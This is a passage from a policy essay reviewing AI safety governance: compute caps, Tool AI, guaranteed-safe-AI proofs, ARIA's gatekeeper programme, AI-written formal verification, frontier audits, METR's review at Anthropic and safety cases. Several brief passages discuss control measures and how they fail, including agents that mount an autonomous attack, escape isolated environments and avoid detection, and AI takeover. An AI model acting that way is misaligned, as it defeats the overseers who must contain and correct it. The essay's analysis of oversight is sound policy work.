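The institute's original proposal placed o3 in RT2, as a general and intelligent system with little autonomy. Leading AI companies have since built agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a task for long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Casey Newton describes the attack as autonomous in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026). Such agents are hard to score as weak in autonomy, so they belong in RT3. Their makers would need a certified proof of controllability, which nobody can currently produce for a large neural network. Governments that adopted the standards unchanged would in effect ban the most capable AI products now on sale.

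A system's tier also depends on the software around the model. The same model might be in RT2 when it answers questions in a chat window and in RT3 once a customer connects it to a web browser and lets it work alone overnight. The institute does not explain whether the customer or the developer would then have to provide the proof.

Police face matching is at the other end of the scale. The software does one job, and an officer usually decides what to do with a match. In 2018 P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported that the best algorithm they tested was about as accurate as trained forensic examiners on difficult pairs of photographs. A system that good would be strong in intelligence and need an RT1 audit. One clearly less accurate than the examiners would fall into RT0, which has no requirements, even though its errors could lead police to stop more innocent people.

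Even the RT1 audit is limited to safety and doesn't cover whom police may look for or where. Under these rules, a chatbot that helps students with chemistry could face stricter requirements than a camera network covering a whole city, because the tiers are based on what a system can do, and a police camera's power comes mainly from the officers and databases behind it.

The institute designed its tiers mainly to keep people in control of AI, and it can fairly leave police powers to human rights law. Aguirre also allows for exceptions, suggesting that an expert AI system for virology should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive, because of what people could do with it. A legislature could make a similar exception for surveillance, but it would then have to judge systems by their uses as well as their abilities.

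### Computing power as a measure of danger

Regulators can apply a compute cap before a model is trained, when many of its abilities are still unknown, because the developer can estimate the number of operations in advance. Governments could also enforce the cap without agreeing on what counts as AGI. The necessary chips are hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, and describes chips that could report their location, or could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence.

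Aguirre concedes that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. When he wrote, no one had used as many as 10^27 operations to train a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the cap, so Anthropic could have trained and sold those models without coming near RT4.

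Better algorithms explain much of this. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. If that rate held from February 2025 to December 2026, a model that needed 10^27 operations at the start would need

10^27 ÷ 6^1.83 ≈ 4 × 10^25

at the end. To keep blocking the same capability, governments would have had to lower the cap about 27-fold in 22 months. The institute had anticipated the problem in general terms, since its 2023 policy allowed an international agency to lower the compute triggers as algorithms improved. Aguirre cited a slower improvement, 2.5-fold a year in image recognition, and warned that even at that rate a limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

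The strongest models may still need more computation. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so its most capable ones could have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that the company's next large model would need about 1.5 × 10^27, which would exceed the cap. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The institute's cap might therefore block the next generation of the largest models but still allow slightly older or more efficient ones.

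Small developers also may not be able to simply copy the improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An estimate based on the largest models could therefore overstate how much a developer with few chips has gained.

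Lowering the cap would create other problems. Sacks objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 operations because it could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. Lower limits are also harder to enforce. About 10,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, worries that agreements based on monitoring large chip clusters will fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters can train dangerous models.

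OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such limits would account for better algorithms but not for what a model learns later, when developers reward it for completing tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites data from Kaplan in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities with evidence of whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing the next model.

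*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much of its computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. Auditors would check the figures. The limit would also cover the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a cap on individual models leaves out. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

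The institute's other tiers do not depend on computing power. A frontier agent trained with 10^25 operations would still be in RT3, and its developer would still need a proof. Without the cap, the scheme would mainly lose the part that foreign inspectors could check most easily.

### Benefits without general autonomous AI

According to the institute, people can obtain almost all of AGI's promised benefits by building Tool AI for specific problems. Its examples include safer roads, better cancer diagnosis, pandemic prevention, education and energy saving. If "Tool AI" is read as broadly as the institute defines it, this claim is almost empty, because a controllable AGI would also be a tool. The claim is more interesting if it means that narrow systems, or general ones with little autonomy, would be enough to provide these benefits.

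AlphaFold is the best evidence for the institute's case for Tool AI. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and it then predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold did this without being able to run a company or hack a website. Driverless taxis likewise reduce crashes without being able to write an essay. However, the institute exaggerates when it claims that Tool AI could save millions of lives a year on the roads. The World Health Organization counts about 1.2 million road deaths a year, so even perfect cars could not save that many.

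The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence on the other side. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, which Anthropic also sells for programming and office work, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI published a solution to another famous problem, whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

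AlphaFold had thousands of known answers to learn from and a clear measure of success. There were no earlier solutions to the Riemann hypothesis to learn from, and nobody knew which branch of mathematics the right idea would come from. General systems seem to have an advantage on this kind of problem because they can combine ideas from different fields and choose their own next step. They found the proofs first, though a specialised mathematical system might eventually have found the same ones.

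These results do not refute the institute's position, though, because most of the benefits on its list concern health, transport or energy rather than mathematics. AI is also unusually easy to use safely in mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof regardless of how it was found. A laboratory could run a general model on an isolated computer and accept only proofs that pass the check. This would give up much of the model's autonomy but keep the mathematical results. The same approach would work less well for running a business or treating a patient, where nobody can check the whole result before it has effects.

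Gwern Branwen made a more basic objection in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only advises people has to wait for them to act, so a competitor who lets it act on its own will often do better. Agents may also learn faster, because they can choose which experiments to run. If this is right, narrow tools could provide most of the benefits in principle, but companies would keep adding autonomy for commercial reasons. That helps the case for binding rules, since a company that held back voluntarily would lose customers. It also means that the rules would give up some benefits, and the phrase "almost all of the benefits" gives little idea of how much would be lost.

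### Falling behind other countries

The institute answers the objection that a country with strict standards would be overtaken. It argues that uncontrollable AGI threatens the country that builds it more than any adversary does, because the first country to build it would soon lose control of it. Once governments understood this, the institute argues, they would adopt standards for their own protection and cooperate to stop others. It also expects strict rules to encourage companies to invent AI that people can verify and trust.

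This argument depends heavily on what governments believe. A government that put the chance of losing control at 90 per cent would have little reason to race, but one that put it at 5 per cent might accept the risk, especially if it expected a hostile rival to do the same. The institute's reply also applies only to uncontrollable AGI. A country could gain a large military or commercial advantage from systems that fall short of that but are still in RT2 or RT3, and a rival that delayed its own systems for approval would lose ground.

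josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work, and reviews ways for the two countries to check on each other. Aguirre largely agrees about the need for cooperation. He writes that at least the United States and China must decide not to build superintelligence, and that each side then needs assurance that the other is not cheating. National standards could still have some effect abroad, because a foreign company would have to meet them to sell its systems in that market. They would not affect what a foreign army uses at home.

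The institute points out that countries have banned other powerful technologies, including biological weapons. That ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly because the treaty had no inspections. Inspections could work better for an AI treaty, since large clusters of chips are easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria. But one participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert AI projects would be easier than supporters of a pause had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

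## Guaranteed safe AI: proving that a system stays within limits

The Future of Life Institute would require a formal proof of safety for AI systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a proof would have to contain. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute. The paper uses bridges to show what theory can add to testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the forces involved, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. AI developers still rely mainly on tests. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release.

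### World model, specification and verifier

In this framework, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, showing that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

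Without a world model, engineers can only restrict how outputs depend on inputs. They could prove that a program never orders a pump to run above a certain speed, but not that the tank won't overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model has to simplify, they want it to allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

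The authors rank kinds of world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The opinions of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
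| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part |
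| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

The two scales are independent, and one system can use different levels for different parts of its surroundings, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A proof that the chance of a violation stays below some limit is weaker but often easier to obtain. Under the framework, an estimate of that limit also counts, provided that it converges on a correct one with more computing time.

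### A tank that provably does not overflow

A water tank is simple enough to show all three components. Let x be the error in the water level, in centimetres above or below the target. Each minute a pump changes the level by u, and rain and customers change it by w, so

next x = x + u + w.

This equation and the assumption that w stays between −1 and 1 together form the world model. The specification is that x stays between −10 and 10, because the tank overflows above that range and the pump draws in air below it. The pump can move the level by at most 2 a minute. Its controller cancels the error if the error is 2 or less, and otherwise pushes the level back by 2.

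Suppose x is somewhere between −10 and 10. There are three cases to check:

- If x is between −2 and 2, the pump cancels it and the next x equals w, which is between −1 and 1.
- If x is between 2 and 10, the next x is x − 2 + w. That is at most 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 and at least 2 − 2 − 1 = −1.
- If x is between −10 and −2, the same calculation with the signs reversed gives a result between −9 and 1.

If x is inside the range at the start of a minute, it is therefore also inside at the end. The same argument applies to every following minute, so x never leaves the range. The proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances over any length of time, which no number of test runs could do.

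If a storm raises w to 3 when the level is on target, the level is 3 centimetres too high after the first minute. After that, the storm adds 3 a minute and the pump removes 2, so x rises by 1 a minute, reaches 10 at the end of the eighth minute and passes it in the ninth. The tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake, because its assumption that w never exceeds 1 no longer holds. The same argument would have worked for any w up to 2, but above that the pump is too weak for any controller to prevent an overflow in a long enough storm.

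Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this kind of doubt in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong in each step, a proven specification should hold in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the model is wrong for one minute in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 minutes but only 36 per cent for a week. For a 99 per cent guarantee over a year, the model could be wrong for at most one minute in about 52 million. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a low rate from weather records alone would take about 300 years of data without an exception. The proof removes the need to test the controller for that long, but justifying the world model raises the same difficulty. For this tank the formula is too pessimistic, since one stormy minute does little harm and an overflow from the target level takes at least nine.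 A designer can use such safety margins to tolerate a somewhat inaccurate model.

### Objections and replies

People are much harder to model than rainfall and pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. Biology raises a similar problem. One of their examples is an automated medical laboratory with a limit on how harmful the molecules it identifies may be. To prove that the laboratory stays within the limit, engineers would need a model that predicts what any new molecule does inside a human body, and no such model exists.

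Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model does not have to predict what people will do. It can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification against each of them, just as the tank model allows any w between −1 and 1 without modelling the weather. This works well if the set is small, for example if a worker can only open or close one valve. But a chatbot's user might do almost anything with advice, and a set wide enough to cover all of that would make most useful answers impossible to prove safe, for the same reason that the tank proof fails once w can exceed 2.

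They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That does not follow as easily as they suggest. The AI's knowledge might be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can audit, and a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker could use, even though the attacker needs only one that works. Their more persuasive reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people find the wrong ones, for example by asking whether "w is at most 1" still holds in a storm.

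Some harms are also hard to specify. Suppose a company wants its chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. The company could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Even the tank's specification is incomplete, because a controller could satisfy it by pumping water into a neighbour's cellar.

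To specify what counts as safe, Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several specifications at once, or learning some concepts from data. They admit that most data about human preferences, however plentiful, fit more than one set of preferences. Their better answer is that many uses need only a definition of safety specific to that use. For a driverless car, the specification could combine traffic law with rules against hitting people. Safety remains hard to specify for general-purpose assistants.

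The last major objection is that proofs about large trained networks do not scale. The paper concedes that formal verification is often difficult even for fairly simple programs, but notes that a verifier may not need to understand the network if it can check the network's output. For example, suppose an opaque neural network chooses u for the tank. Before the pump acts, a small program checks whether x + u lies between −9 and 9. If it does, no disturbance of up to 1 can push the level out of range, and the pump applies u. Otherwise, the program switches to the simple controller, whose choice always passes the check. The proof holds even if the network is badly trained or hostile.

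This depends on having a safe fallback and a rule that a computer can check before each action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on agents built on language models. Checking actions during use is the most mature method and the only one with proven use in commercial products, but it gives guarantees only for the next step or a short period. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. No method in the survey was sound, complete, scalable and tied to the real meaning of the task while also leaving the agent useful.

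### Britain's gatekeeper programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began with much the same idea. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI agent operate only within agreed limits. It would have three AI components. One would help experts write the world model and specification. Another would train a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. The third would search for proofs that the agent's chance of causing serious harm stayed below a limit, and a separate, formally verified program would check those proofs. In the tank example, the three components would write the equation, train the controller and find the proof.

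Dalrymple wanted an organisation to be using such a system by the end of the programme, perhaps to balance an electricity grid or manage a supply chain. He hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and provided more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

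ARIA has since dropped much of this. In 2025 it invited applications by 1 October for a single £18 million grant to run the machine-learning work, then abandoned the selection. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

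The agency also cancelled the second phase of work on physical systems, though existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk models off the open market. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

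In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot easily break. There is good evidence that formal proof can help. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components held up when testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA is offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a verified security product, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and other teams will use AI tools to attack those products.

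The programme's results so far are mostly theory and preparation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as closed and others as active. These projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. The toolkit is due to be open source. The programme ends in late 2027 and, without the second phase of physical applications, is unlikely to show whether a gatekeeper can run a power grid profitably. ARIA now mainly aims to strengthen the systems that a dangerous AI might attack, which would help even without any proof about the AI itself.

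### Proofs written by AI

ARIA was right to expect general models to become good at formal proof. AI models can write proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that an AI's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again.

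This works best in mathematics. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article by the formal verification company Galois, reports that AI has helped solve several long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems have also taken proofs that won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, translated them into Lean and filled in missing steps. None of these proofs needs a model of the physical world, and mathematicians had usually agreed on the exact statement long before anyone proved it.

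Software is harder, and until recently verifying it took enormous effort. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives figures for seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers verified by hand. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code and its main proofs have about 165,000, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. Adding one group of features took about another person-year of proof work. Donaldson had largely moved from formal proof to random testing because proofs did not scale, but in late 2025 he noticed a sharp improvement in AI models. He used a model to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, with no previous experience of the language. He now works on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software, particularly the software that runs AI models for their users.

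In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a much larger effort, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. These libraries already had tests that fed them random inputs to try to make them crash. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million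 lines.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 specified entry points to the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, so it does not establish that the libraries are secure overall. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor. A program can also run without crashing and still give a wrong answer, and ruling that out requires a separate proof. Claude provided one for the part of Linux that handles a common compression format.

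In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) announced in *AlphaProof Code* that they had used AI agents to prove several security properties of the main software library for the messaging protocol Signal. The proofs apply to the machine code that processors run. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that users have to trust because nobody has proved them correct.

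Smaller teams can now do this work too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about everything a Linux process does while running one program, on the type of processor found in most PCs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist with consumer AI subscriptions built and verified a system in five weeks, from the application down to a finished chip design. The specialist does not claim that others could do the same.

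### Checking what was proved

These advances greatly reduce the verifier's work, but people still have to make sure that the model and specification are right. The 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project are only 0.4 per cent of the length of the proofs, but three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. A serious mistake in them could leave Signal open to an attack that the proofs appear to rule out.

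AI is much less reliable at this part of the job. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects results from several benchmarks. When frontier AI systems wrote formal models of real software, they scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on whether the model matched the code. When asked to model the program Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. In another study, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 per cent of all the translations meant the same as the original, so about a third of the accepted ones were wrong.

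A proof can be valid but worthless if it rests on an impossible assumption. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that the answer was 51 and asked it to translate the claim into Lean. The system declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. The false claim became provable because anything follows from an impossible assumption. Proof checkers do not catch this error because the reasoning from the assumption is correct.

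Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the examples support their view. They recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules instead of asking an AI to paraphrase it, or at least running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. The Anthropic and Google teams avoided much of the problem by reasoning about machine code directly. Their main world model describes a processor, which manufacturers build to follow a written manual, but nobody has a comparable manual for the weather, a cell or a crowd.

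The proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries also concern ordinary programs, not the trained networks that wrote them. They make those programs harder to attack, but they do not show that Claude will refuse to help an attacker. A company that did prove something about its own AI would still have to persuade outsiders. As Ammann notes, a regulator needs a good reason to believe that a proof is about the system the company actually runs.

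## Independent audits and a standards body for frontier AI

Independent audits are one way to persuade outsiders that a company's safety claims are true, and companies can already buy audits against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and routines a company uses to manage its AI. The company has to assess risks, including those to people outside it, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company may leave some out if it explains why.

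Private firms such as BSI and Schellman issue ISO 42001 certificates. National accreditors, including UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that these firms are competent, partly against ISO/IEC 42006, a newer standard for auditing AI management systems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions ISO 42001 as one of several standards that inform the company's approach.

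An ISO 42001 audit does not establish that a model is safe. Suppose a company's policy is to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor would ask who runs the test, whether they ran it on the latest model, and whether managers discussed the result. But ISO 42001 sets no pass mark for such a test, so a company could follow its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

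### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a much deeper inspection. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that already review AI companies, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. The paper sorts audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit can give.

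| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors question several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and see a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the internals of key systems, records of computing power, safety cases and staff | That the areas they did not sample resemble those they did, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
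| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and physical tests of chips | That nobody has found a flaw in well-studied cryptography or a completely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

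An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors would also rerun some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and use records and interviews to find out whether managers followed their own rules for releasing it. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

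They want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A company may control its public chatbot well while its engineers use a stronger version with wider permissions. It may also protect the chatbot against misuse but guard the trained network badly, so a thief could copy the network and run it without the safety filters.

The upper two levels cannot yet be achieved, mainly because they have to work even if a company hides things. At AAL-3, auditors would need to rule out a large secret training run. If a company owned 100,000 chips and its records accounted for 95,000, auditors would have to establish whether the other 5,000 had sat idle or trained an undisclosed model. Because the company could falsify its records, the paper calls for cryptographic evidence of which computations took place, but the methods for producing it are still immature.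 For AAL-4, auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and several separate teams would check the same claims. The paper compares this to arms control and suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

Deep access also risks leaks. Software that lets outsiders test a model without copying it could help, but when the paper appeared, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried such a system only on small models. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since a few million dollars a year is little for companies that spend billions on computing. Finding qualified people is harder, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Under the paper's proposal, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, but others on the team could keep theirs if they disclosed them.

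### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a real review on which to try the scale. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. Such a speed-up matters for safety because dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards for them. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for it.

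A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of the data, which also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

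METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

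The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyses the data. Other analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

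Confidential scores from unreleased models do not fit the claim that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. The difference is good evidence for Brundage's view that reviewers need non-public information.

But the public cannot check most of what METR saw. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and people who fear a race should share it, but Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings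 depended on them, and it published a table of the topics it could not discuss. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

The review falls somewhere between the first and second levels of the AAL scale. It resembled AAL-2 in its eleven-week length and its use of internal records and interviews across the company. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, and AAL-2 auditors would normally see records of that division. METR studied one question rather than the safety of the whole company, and a review at this depth would probably miss deliberate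 deception.

An independent audit could catch a misleading public summary. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up research considerably, but had not doubled its pace. METR read a confidential version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the confidential one, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from Anthropic's numbers that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning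 threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A rule that applies at 2 therefore has to specify what a company must do when its best estimate is 1.9 and the true value could easily be 1.5 or 2.8. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, so doubt counts against them. On the same principle, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed once it could no longer rule out a doubling. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

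### OpenAI's safety cases

An auditor's job is easier if the company has written down why it believes its system is safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers do this in a safety case, which could guide both their own decisions and those of regulators. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safety cases to the company's own process, with one review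 before staff may use a new model and another before public release.

A safety case for letting AI agents work inside the company might rest on three arguments: the agents will not try to cause harm, they cannot get out of their isolated environment, and staff would notice and stop them if they did. If each argument had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the three were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a thousand. But safeguards can fail from a shared cause, as when one tsunami disabled nearly all the generators at Fukushima. An agent clever enough to escape may also know how to avoid being noticed, so the real figure could be much closer to one in ten.

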